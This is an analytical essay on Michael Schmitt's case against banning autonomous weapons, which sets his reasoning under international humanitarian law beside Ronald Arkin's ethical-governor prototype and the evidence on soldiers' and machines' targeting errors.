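# Michael N. Schmitt's argument that autonomous weapons might comply with humanitarian law better than humans

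## The rules of attack and the dispute over a ban

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued since the early 2010s over whether to ban such weapons. Michael N. Schmitt, an American specialist in international humanitarian law (the law governing the conduct of war, also known as the law of armed conflict), was an early opponent of a ban. In two 2013 articles, the second written with the military lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, he argued that autonomous weapon systems may in some settings harm civilians less than weapons under human control, so a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. He presented this as a possibility. By his own account, nobody had yet built a fully autonomous weapon, so he had no performance record to cite.

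In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, which investigates and campaigns against abuses in war, published *Losing Humanity* with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. The report urgently called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt (2013) replied the following February in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He was then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, but he wrote in his own name. He described Human Rights Watch's work as "deservedly influential" and said that he and the organisation usually agreed, but he disagreed with it this time.

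In passages Schmitt quotes, Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would fail at the judgements the law demands of soldiers. It said they could not "sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians", especially in present-day wars, where fighters often wear no uniform, and would lack the human qualities needed to assess a person's intentions. It also argued that weighing civilian harm against military gain takes more than balancing numbers, and that no programmer could reproduce the psychology behind human judgement. It added that robots would feel no compassion, which can hold soldiers back from killing civilians, so a dictator could send them against his own people without fear that they would turn on him.

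Schmitt called the proposed ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". He accepted that some conceivable autonomous weapon systems would break the law, but not that all would. He also thought the proposal premature, because it rested on guesses about machines that did not exist.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

Schmitt took his definition from a directive that the US Department of Defense issued in the same month as *Losing Humanity*. It covers any weapon that, once someone has switched it on, can "select and engage targets" without further help from a human operator. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, who are also lawyers opposed to a ban, adopted the same wording in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014). The definition's scope depends on what "select" means. A landmine explodes under a footstep with no human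 involved, and Anderson and colleagues concede that it would arguably qualify if selecting a target meant only reacting to a trigger. They confine their argument to systems designed to choose among possible targets, and the wider dispute is about those systems too. Someone still has to program the limits within which such a system works, and Schmitt expected operators to restrict it to a set area and to targets that meet set criteria.

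A fire-and-forget missile falls outside the definition. The pilot picks the target, and the missile locks on to it, then flies and strikes without help. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and they were common long before 2012.

Patriot, the American land-based missile defence system, can engage an incoming missile on its own while a human operator supervises and can override it. The Pentagon's directive expressly includes human-supervised weapons, so Patriot counts as an autonomous weapon system, as do the Aegis system on American warships and Israel's Iron Dome. Few people want to ban these systems. They shoot at other machines in settings where, as Anderson and colleagues note, the risk to civilians is small. Schmitt and Human Rights Watch disagreed about fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without human supervision.

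The definition also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a human who decides on the attack. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot searches for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who then chooses whether to pull the trigger. They then imagine small design changes. The machine might start the attack itself unless the operator vetoes it. Later it might fire unaided and request authorization only when it estimates that civilian harm will exceed a certain level. They describe the line between highly automated and autonomous systems as very thin and, in practice, unstable. If an operator approved every suggestion without checking it, the software would still count as decision support, but the people under attack would notice little difference.

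Schmitt's remark that no such weapons had "even left the drawing board" is now out of date. Countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force against them without human intervention, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely deployed.

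### What the law asks of an attacker

The rules at issue come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States is not a party to it, but Schmitt treats the main rules as customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from state practice and binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 contains the general principle, and Articles 51 and 52 prohibit attacks on civilians and civilian objects. A soldier may shoot at an enemy rifleman but not at the farmer in the next field. If the farmer picks up a rifle and joins the fight, he loses his protection for as long as he takes a direct part in it. This exception makes distinction hard for any attacker, since a person's status can depend on what he is doing at that moment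 rather than on what he wears. Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as shelling a town without aiming at any particular military objective in it. States don't fully agree on what a military objective is. The United States includes things that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, but other states and scholars dispute this, so anyone programming an autonomous weapon would have to choose which definition to use.

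Article 50's doubt rule requires an attacker to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian. A sentry who sees a figure at dusk and cannot tell whether he is carrying a rifle or a spade should ordinarily hold his fire. Schmitt reads the rule as barring an attack only when the doubt is serious enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. Such an attacker may also consider the danger to his own troops, the value of the target and the chance of a better opportunity later. Schmitt would tolerate more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet district. The text of Article 50 has no such threshold, so his reading lets attackers act with more doubt than a literal one. Article 52 sets up a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, although lawyers disagree about whether it binds states outside the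 treaty.

An attack on a lawful target can still be illegal. The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Schmitt's example is a strike on an enemy command post that will probably kill five civilians. The strike brings a large advantage early in the war but much less once the enemy's forces are in disarray and close to defeat, when the same five deaths may be excessive. The treaty doesn't specify how to weigh lives against military advantage. For this reason, Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could program the judgement, and Schmitt agreed that a machine would find military advantage harder to assess than civilian harm.

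Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians. They must also give effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. For example, if cutting transmission lines would disrupt the enemy's command as effectively as bombing electrical substations, with less risk to civilians, they must cut the lines.

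These precautions are required only when "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. A commander with a surveillance drone should normally use it to check an area before launching an autonomous weapon system into it, unless the drone is needed more urgently elsewhere. Article 57 also requires attackers to choose the feasible weapon or method likely to harm civilians least, without loss of military advantage. This choice-of-means rule is the basis of Schmitt's case against a ban. He found it hard to explain why *Losing Humanity* had left precautions out.

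### The reasonable attacker

All four rules depend on judgement, which must be reasonable under international humanitarian law but need not be correct. The reasonableness standard compares an attacker's decision with what a reasonable attacker would have done with the information available at the time. Schmitt stresses that the decision must be assessed from the moment before the attack. If a commander reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians and it kills fifteen, he has not violated proportionality, provided that five deaths were not excessive in relation to the advantage he anticipated. A commander who expected a massacre for a trivial gain had no right to order the attack, even if the bomb failed to explode.

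The proportionality standard is loose, as its defenders accept. In its commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war, allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment" and appeals to their common sense and good faith. Schmitt draws on this when he says that neither a human nor a machine has to be perfect. He complains that his opponents seem to ask more of autonomous weapon systems than of weapons with a person at the controls. Enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries and sometimes fooled human soldiers, but this has never made the soldiers' weapons illegal.

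Because the test is forward-looking, casualty figures alone do not show whether machines or soldiers comply better with the law. Less harm and better compliance will often go together, but an attack with a weapon that kills fewer civilians may still be unlawful, and a careful attack may go terribly wrong.

It is also less clear whose reasonableness counts when a machine picks the target. Schmitt starts with the person who launches it. An operator who sends an autonomous weapon system into a situation where excessive civilian harm is likely has broken the proportionality rule, whatever the machine then selects. This keeps a human answerable, and it also moves part of the judgement earlier, to when the operator may know the area and the kind of target but not the particular person or vehicle the system will attack.

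### Illegal weapons and illegal uses

Schmitt's main legal complaint was that Human Rights Watch had confused the question of whether a weapon is unlawful per se with the question of whether it is used unlawfully. A weapon that is unlawful per se is illegal however carefully an army uses it. Biological weapons, for example, are illegal even against enemy troops. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it has used it unlawfully. A weapon can be unlawful per se because nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or because nobody can control its effects, as with a contagious disease.

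Schmitt's example is the Scud, the inaccurate ballistic missile that Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. The missile itself was lawful, because an army could lawfully fire it at troops in open desert. Some Scuds did hit very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians, but Iraq also launched them repeatedly towards cities. Those attacks were unlawful even though the cities contained military objectives, because the missiles were too inaccurate to hit any of them reliably.

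Schmitt applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapon systems. He argues that even a system that cannot tell a civilian from a combatant can be lawful per se, because some battlefields have no civilians on them. His examples are an attack on a tank formation in remote desert and one at sea far from shipping routes. Such a system would need limits on where or for how long it could operate, to stop it from straying among civilians. But an anti-personnel system meant for urban fighting is unlawful per se if it cannot distinguish fighters from residents. Schmitt thought few autonomous weapon systems would fail the test.

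This is a strong answer to the charge that existing law already forbids every autonomous weapon system, but it is less reassuring about how armies would use them. States must review the legality of new weapons, but Schmitt acknowledges that a review generally leaves out proportionality and precautions, since both depend on the circumstances of each attack. Most of the protection for civilians then depends on commanders in the field, and he remarks that the unlawful use of lawful weapons is "far from rare". The Scud example also does not count against a new treaty, because states can agree to give up a weapon that the general law permits, as many have done with cluster munitions. To argue against such a treaty, Schmitt had to show what civilians might lose by it.

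Governments have made no such agreement on autonomous weapon systems. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty. A review conference of the treaty ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This wording leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted a large majority for binding rules, but as ABC News explains, any single country can block them under the consensus procedure.

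## Schmitt's argument, premise by premise

Schmitt did not set out his argument as a list. Its core is a short passage on precautions in attack in his first article, which he repeated almost word for word in the second, Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013). Combined with points he makes elsewhere in the two articles, it runs as follows:

1. The law may not demand more of autonomous weapon systems than of weapons that humans operate.
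2. Human judgement sometimes fails in combat, even when instruments show the truth.
3. An autonomous weapon system may in some settings harm civilians less than a human-controlled weapon, because it carries non-lethal arms, has better sensors or makes better decisions in dangerous or fast-changing conditions.
4. The choice-of-means rule forbids the autonomous weapon system where it would do more harm and a human-controlled weapon is feasible. Where the autonomous weapon system would do less harm, the rule favours it.
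5. A ban would therefore leave some attackers lawfully using the more harmful weapon.

The argument depends most on the claim that machines may do less harm, for which Schmitt had the least evidence.

### One standard for machines and people

Schmitt and Thurnher turn Schmitt's earlier complaint about unequal standards into a legal rule and give a practical reason for it. If a weapon became illegal whenever fighters disguised as civilians could fool it, fighters would have another reason to disguise themselves, because doing so would remove their enemy's weapons from the battlefield.

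Schmitt and Thurnher do not hold machines to a lower standard than people either. When there is doubt about a target, they suggest that the machine should hold fire if a reasonable human attacker with the same information would. They also cite scholars who think an autonomous weapon's sensors and targeting software must be at least "comparable" to those of crewed or remotely piloted aircraft. These arguments concern existing law, and some critics reply that machines should not be judged by comparison with soldiers.

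### Two human mistakes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them to attack, but the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The official investigation, which Schmitt quotes, concluded that stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. It used the term "scenario fulfillment" for the way people bend incoming data to fit what they expect.

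Schmitt's other case is from 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The fighter pilots had flown close enough to look at the helicopters but mistook them for Iraqi ones. The crew of an American radar plane monitoring the area also made mistakes.

The two cases support Schmitt's conclusion that "a man in the loop is not a panacea", but they don't show that a machine would have decided better. The Vincennes's computers measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but that is much easier than working out whether an aircraft is civilian. In the Black Hawk case, Schmitt mentions no instrument that had identified the helicopters correctly. Two selected cases also can't give an error rate, which would require knowing how often crews in similar situations got it right and how often a machine would have done so.

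Automated defences have also killed in error. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three coalition airmen. Schmitt does not discuss these deaths. Human operators were supervising the batteries, so it is hard to tell how far the automation was at fault. Still, a critic could cite the Patriot shootdowns against automation much as Schmitt cites the Vincennes against human control.

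Schmitt answered Human Rights Watch's point about compassion by arguing that emotion can also "unleash the basest of instincts", and pointed to Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. Schmitt and Thurnher add the ICRC's 2011 observation that a robot is not affected by the loss of colleagues or by self-interest, and that soldiers' record of respecting the law is far from perfect. They also point out that aircrews routinely fire at targets they cannot see, in one case with a missile that flies more than 100 nautical miles. Compassion for the people targeted has little chance to influence such attacks, yet nobody seriously calls these weapons illegal.

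Emotion can clearly both prevent and cause the killing of civilians, but we cannot tell from this which effect is larger. The reply also does little to answer Human Rights Watch's example of a dictator who sends robots against his own people. In that case the dictator orders the atrocity, and human soldiers' reluctance to obey may be the only thing that could stop it.

### How a machine might do less harm

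In his first article, Schmitt gave three ways an autonomous weapon system might spare civilians. It could carry non-lethal weapons that crewed systems lack, its sensors could be more precise, or it could make better decisions than a human in a particular environment, "such as a very dangerous one". In the second article, he added rapidly changing environments. He offered these as possibilities and cited no tests of them.

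Schmitt said most about sensors. Sensors available in 2013 could already measure an object's shape, size and speed, identify its type of propulsion and material, and intercept its communications. Some could watch a possible target for a long time, so that the weapon could strike when few other people were near. Schmitt also expected software that would recognise particular people by sight. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledged in a footnote that others were less hopeful, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thought sensors at the time could tell little more than that something resembled a human.

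Better sensors and non-lethal arms don't require autonomy, so they are not really arguments for it. An army could fit both to a remotely piloted drone, or pass the sensor data through a decision-support system to a human who decides whether to fire. Only the claim about better decisions requires a machine that selects targets itself. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that remote control may not be enough, because an enemy can jam the link between drone and operator or attack it by cyber means, and future combat may move too fast for a human to keep up. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest when the operator is cut off or too slow, but nobody can correct the machine's mistakes in those situations.

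Schmitt and Thurnher argue that an autonomous weapon could wait for doubt about a target to clear when a soldier might not. A soldier who waits to find out whether an approaching man is armed may die if he is, so the soldier has a reason to shoot early. An autonomous weapon has no need to preserve itself, so its users could program it to hold fire until someone fires at it, or even to sacrifice itself to reveal a combatant, an idea Schmitt and Thurnher take from Arkin. Once the man has fired, there is much less doubt about whether he is a lawful target. In their similar example from cyber warfare, a system that detects an intruder issues a warning and strikes back only if the intrusion continues.

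This is probably the most persuasive part of their case, since it identifies a cause of mistaken killings and a way to remove it. But they acknowledge that other unmanned systems share this advantage, so a remotely operated robot could wait in the same way. An army would also have to accept losing the machines, which may be easy with a cheap drone but harder with an expensive vehicle that a mission depends on. Schmitt and Thurnher count a weapon system's survivability among the military considerations that affect what is feasible, which gives a commander some grounds for letting a valuable machine fire sooner.

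### Limits that humans set in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher proposed that humans should make the difficult judgements about proportionality and doubt beforehand and give them to the machine as numbers.

Schmitt and Thurnher start from a procedure that armed forces already use to estimate how many civilians an attack will kill. It accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. A machine could make the same calculation, but it could not easily judge the military value of destroying the target. A human would therefore set a maximum number of civilian deaths for each type of target. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that one civilian death per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in a high-intensity war. A system with that limit would not attack a tank if it expected to kill two civilians nearby. If the commander thought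 that destroying a tank no longer justified any civilian deaths, and could not change the limit, he would have to refrain from using the system.

With an adjustable system, he could change the number before launch or by remote control. Schmitt and Thurnher also expected later systems to adjust it themselves within rules set by humans, for example by allowing more harm when they found a concentration of tanks, or a tank heading for the front rather than away from it.

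Limits for doubt would work in much the same way. The machine would estimate how likely it was that a person was a lawful target. The estimate would fall if the figure was small, and so possibly a child, and rise if the person was firing a weapon. Humans would decide how much doubt should stop an attack. Schmitt tolerates more doubt in battle than in a quiet area, so the same system could be lawful to use in battle but not in a quiet area. Operators might tighten the limit remotely if displaced civilians were reported to be on the move.

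Schmitt and Thurnher call these limits "shut-down criteria" and compare them to the rules of engagement that armies give their soldiers, which are often stricter than the law. In their view humans still make the subjective judgements the law requires, but make them earlier. The programmer makes some of them, and the commander must decide whether the settings suit the place where he plans to use the weapon. Strictly speaking, then, it is the commander who complies with the law or breaks it, and a machine can only make it easier or harder for him to comply.

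Judgements made in advance also go out of date. A commander might set a system's limits after studying how people move through a district, but their habits might change before the system attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the longer a system runs after its last programming, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Enemy jamming of communications is one of their main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons, but they add that it makes operators less likely to be able to adjust a system.

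### The choice-of-means rule in numbers

In an invented example, a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot. He expects a strike by a crewed aircraft to kill four civilians, which is lawful because those deaths are not excessive given the depot's value. An autonomous weapon would be just as likely to destroy the depot. The rule favours the autonomous weapon if he expects it to kill one civilian, but forbids it if he expects it to kill six, in which case he must send the aircraft. Schmitt thought this should "significantly temper" the worries of those who want a ban, because the law already rules out an autonomous weapon where a feasible human-controlled one would do less harm.

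However, the prohibition applies only if the human-controlled weapon is no less likely to succeed and using it poses no significant risk to its operator. Suppose the enemy surrounds the depot with air defences that may well kill the pilot. The crewed strike may then no longer be feasible in the legal sense. If so, the commander could lawfully use the machine and expect six civilian deaths instead of four, provided six was not excessive.

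| Expected deaths, crewed strike | Expected deaths, machine strike | Danger to the pilot | What the rule means for the commander | If a treaty bans the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Low | He should use the machine | Crewed strike, 4 deaths |
| 4 | 6 | Low | He may not use the machine | Crewed strike, 4 deaths |
| 4 | 6 | Serious | He may be allowed to use the machine | Crewed strike, 4 deaths, or no strike |

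Schmitt and Thurnher give only a general test for how much danger to a pilot outweighs two more civilian deaths: the law requires an attacker to accept extra risk if a reasonable attacker would do so. They acknowledge "a fair degree of elasticity" in this rule, which will often favour using a machine with nobody aboard, especially against strong defences. A remotely piloted drone would reduce the problem because it also keeps the pilot out of danger. If a drone strike was just as likely to succeed and would kill four civilians, as the crewed strike would, the commander could not choose the autonomous machine that would kill six, unless jamming made the drone unusable.

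The rule also depends on the commander being able to predict how many civilians each weapon will kill, which may be very hard for a new kind of weapon. Jonathan Herbach argued that nobody could predict how well an autonomous combat robot would spare civilians, and that the duty of precaution therefore weighed against fielding one. Schmitt and Thurnher replied in a footnote that they disagreed with his view of both the facts and the law, but did not explain why. Herbach's objection seems weaker for a machine that attacks ships at sea than for one that looks for gunmen in a town, because an army could test the naval machine thoroughly.

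### What a ban would change

The choice-of-means rule compares only the weapons available to an attacker. If a treaty banned the autonomous weapon system, the crewed strike on the depot would remain lawful, and the commander would carry it out expecting four deaths instead of one. Schmitt had this case in mind, and his reasoning about it is sound.

A ban would save civilian lives where the law lets a commander use the more harmful machine to protect a pilot. Without the machine, he might send the aircraft, with two fewer expected civilian deaths, or he might decide that the depot was not worth a pilot's life and cancel the attack. Schmitt considers only the deaths that a ban could cause. He also writes as though an army without the machine would attack anyway, although he counts low risk to the attacker among the advantages of autonomous weapons. Commanders may well order more attacks when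 they have no crew to lose. Whether a ban would increase or reduce deaths overall depends on how often each situation arises, which Schmitt does not estimate.

His argument also concerns reducing lawful harm, which is different from reducing violations. The crewed strike on the depot was lawful before the machine existed, and it would be lawful again under a ban. The ban would lead to three more expected deaths but no violations. The machine makes a new violation possible, because a commander who has it available and sends the aircraft anyway may violate the choice-of-means rule.

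Schmitt writes that a ban "would actually place civilians and civilian property at greater risk". He words this as a prediction, but it follows from his earlier claim that an autonomous weapon system "may" do less harm, so it can be no more certain than that claim. In his more careful conclusion, he concedes that the technology was not yet advanced enough for anyone to say authoritatively that it would offer less harmful options than human-operated weapons, but adds that nobody could rule this out.

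### What Schmitt has said since

In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Schmitt responded with *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Might be Smarter Than Banning Them*, published on Just Security, a website about law and national security. He found the letter's logic "viscerally appealing" but kept his main argument and in some respects extended it. He wrote that autonomous weapons "will often out-perform humans" at identifying targets, spotting civilians at risk and calling off attacks that have become legally doubtful, though he added that sometimes they will not. His claim was stronger than the one he made in 2013, and he supported it only with general remarks about fear and confusion in combat and about pilots who trusted their instincts over their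 instruments.

He also argued that a commander who has an autonomous weapon that can avoid or reduce harm to civilians is legally required to use it, a duty the 2013 articles had only implied. He named the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radars and attacks them, as an existing autonomous weapon, although two years earlier he had said that no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage.

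On other points he had become more cautious. Schmitt said it gave him "great pause" when an expert told him it could not be absolutely ruled out that a very advanced learning system might one day learn to kill everyone instead of only lawful targets. He had little doubt that people would use autonomous weapons to commit war crimes. He was open to a later ban, but thought states would more readily accept limits, such as a prohibition on using the weapons in cities. His argument from civilian lives fits such limits better than it fits a general refusal to regulate, because a partial ban could still let armies use the machines where they do less harm.

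Schmitt and Sean Watts now lead a project to write a guide to the law for commanders and their legal advisers. The project is expected to continue into 2027, according to the Lieber Institute's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* page. The project description takes no position on whether machines would harm civilians less than human-controlled weapons.

Autonomous weapons have begun to kill people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, and reports that machines of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the Bakhmut attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such an attack could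 be lawful by Schmitt's standards in a field with no civilians. But a weapon that kills everything in its area has little of the discrimination needed to spare civilians in a town.

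## Arkin's thesis and the evidence on soldiers and machines

Schmitt argued that a machine might do less harm than a person, but he said little about how to build such a machine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who ran a robot laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to explain how in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article based mainly on his 2009 book. He hypothesised that autonomous robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, though never perfectly. He used "ethical" mostly to mean obeying the laws of war, which he expected to save civilian lives and property.

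Arkin gave six reasons why robots might comply with the law better than human soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Engineers can build it without the fear and anger that drive some soldiers to crimes. It need not fall into the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators blamed in the Vincennes case. It could carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that penetrates walls, and it could combine information from many sources faster than a person. Robots serving alongside soldiers could also watch everyone's conduct and report violations, and their presence alone might deter some violations.

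Schmitt also used several of these reasons, but not the last. That one is a weak reason for arming a robot, since an unarmed robot could also watch and report.

In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, a guest essay for IEEE Spectrum, Arkin wrote that he had in mind ethical robots for wars between states and narrowly defined situations, not as a short-term goal for the counterinsurgency wars of the time. He thought the work would take considerable time even there. Yet his main evidence about soldiers comes from the counterinsurgency war in Iraq.

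### The Army survey

In August 2006 a US Army team began an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. The results appeared in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team mainly assessed the troops' mental health, but for the first time it also asked about battlefield ethics.

Arkin called the findings disturbing. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. About 10% admitted mistreating noncombatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Angry troops were about twice as likely to do so. When the team asked whether they would turn in a comrade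 for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say yes.

The published figures do not all match. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives results for the soldiers alone, of whom 13% admitted needlessly damaging property and 6% admitted hitting or kicking a noncombatant. Its table shows that 44% of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's figure implies about 55%.

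The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, interpreted the findings more charitably. She said that anger was normal in troops who had seen friends killed, and that good leadership had kept them from acting on it (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). Her claim about leadership is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating people.

The survey supports Arkin's view that soldiers' conduct leaves room for improvement. But it is a poor guide to how large the problem is, because officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat, as Jelinek (2007) reported in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*. The acts that troops admitted were also mostly less serious than killing. The answers don't show how often soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter, which matters more to Schmitt's argument than whether they mistreat people.

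Human conduct can also improve without robots. Warner and colleagues studied an infantry brigade in Iraq whose officers led 60-to-90-minute discussions of ethical dilemmas, using clips from war films. Before the training, 13.6% of the soldiers surveyed admitted damaging property needlessly. About three months after it, 5.0% of a second sample did, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no control group, so other changes may explain the results, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. Even so, a robot that outperformed the soldiers of 2006 would not necessarily outperform better-trained ones.

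### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of software meant to stop a robot from making unlawful attacks. The team called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the program that controls the robot and the robot's weapons. When the control program proposes an attack, the software goes through four checks:

1. The robot's recognition software has already classed the target, for example as a combatant, and attached a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that humans set before the mission, the robot does not attack.
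2. The governor turns the sensor and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It compares them with coded prohibitions taken from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. At least one active rule must also require the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If none does, the governor blocks the attack even though nothing prohibits it.
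4. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians. Starting with the most effective weapon, it looks for the release point that would destroy the target with the least damage. If the damage would still be too great for a target of that importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

In the last check, the prototype rated a target's military importance from 1 to 5. It allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The team invented these limits for the demonstration. They work much like the thresholds that Schmitt and Thurnher wanted humans to set in advance. After blocking an attack, the governor reports which rule was responsible, and the robot continues its mission.

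The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose control program tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it was permitted to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor found a point from which a 500-pound bomb would destroy the convoy and leave both buildings undamaged, and it allowed the attack even though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi. The drone also carried missiles with a far smaller blast, but the team estimated that each missile had only a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. Since the governor starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result,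 it never compared the bomb with a missile that might have left the people in the taxi unharmed.

The demonstrations show that a program can apply some rules of war consistently once it has the right facts. But in both scenarios the drone already had the information that its targets were enemy forces, and the cemetery and the hospital were easy to map. If the recognition software had classed mourning villagers as soldiers with high confidence, and the funeral had been in an open field, the governor could not have detected the mistake. The team acknowledged that accurate identification was a "major assumption" of its research. Arkin also listed better recognition of combatants and noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve.

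### Where Arkin and Schmitt differ

| | Schmitt in 2013 | Arkin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Autonomous weapons may in some settings harm civilians less than human-controlled weapons | Robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers |
| Strength of the claim | A possibility that nobody could yet confirm or rule out | A firm personal conviction, though he thought it too early to say whether his own project would succeed |
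| Main evidence | Two mistaken shootdowns and the sensors of the time | The Army survey, the history of atrocities and a simulated prototype |
| Who complies with the law | The people who program, launch and command the weapon | The robot, within rules that people have coded |
| Policy | No ban; apply existing law | A moratorium while research continues, then a ban if the robots cannot reduce civilian harm |

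Arkin's argument starts from soldiers' crimes and mistakes. Schmitt's also covers harm that the law permits, so it would hold even if every soldier obeyed the law. The Army survey therefore supports Schmitt's argument less than Arkin's. Better sensors or a more accurate weapon would strengthen Schmitt's argument even if they did not reduce crimes.

The two men also disagreed about what to do before the evidence was available. Schmitt thought it "would arguably be irresponsible" to ban the weapons at that stage. He added that states had hardly ever banned a weapon before anyone fielded it, and that the one modern exception was lasers designed to blind people permanently. In his view, an army may use an autonomous weapon as soon as a particular use is lawful.

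In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) wanted armies not to use the weapons until someone had shown them to be "safe and effective", meaning that they outperformed soldiers in avoiding civilian casualties. He also wanted robots to work with soldiers, not replace them. Arkin was more confident than Schmitt about what the machines could become, but he would have kept them out of war for longer.

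### Human and machine limits

Both men needed evidence that a machine could make better targeting decisions than a person. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller complained that the debate focused on the limits of machines and neglected those of soldiers. They called systematic comparison of the two "entirely non-existent" and suggested that researchers might begin one by listing the mental tasks that a rule of war demands and assessing how well soldiers and machines perform each.

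One of their two scenarios is based on a real attack in Afghanistan. Women were cutting grass with sickles in an area where the enemy had attacked before. American soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and mistook the women for men because they had removed their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one woman and injured four others aged six to seventeen.

Trabucco and Heller link such mistakes to research on human attention and judgement. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear impair performance, and gunners identify vehicles less accurately when they must listen to orders at the same time. Soldiers who expect to meet the enemy tend to take unknown vehicles for enemy ones. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

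They also cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. That share is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few American vehicles. It is also not an error rate, since it leaves out all the occasions on which American gunners correctly held their fire.

A machine does not get tired or frightened, and it can watch a scene for longer than a soldier. But Trabucco and Heller rate machines as weaker at recognising objects, especially in cities, and weakest at judgement. Their most encouraging figure is for a security scanner that identifies the type of weapon a person carries through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. Visibility is far worse on a battlefield, and knowing that a man has a rifle does not show whether he is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals.

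They also argue that a machine, unlike a soldier, would not take people for fighters merely because it expected to find the enemy. This seems too generous, because a recognition program learns from examples. If fighters are more common in those examples than where an army uses the program, it may well classify too many people as fighters.

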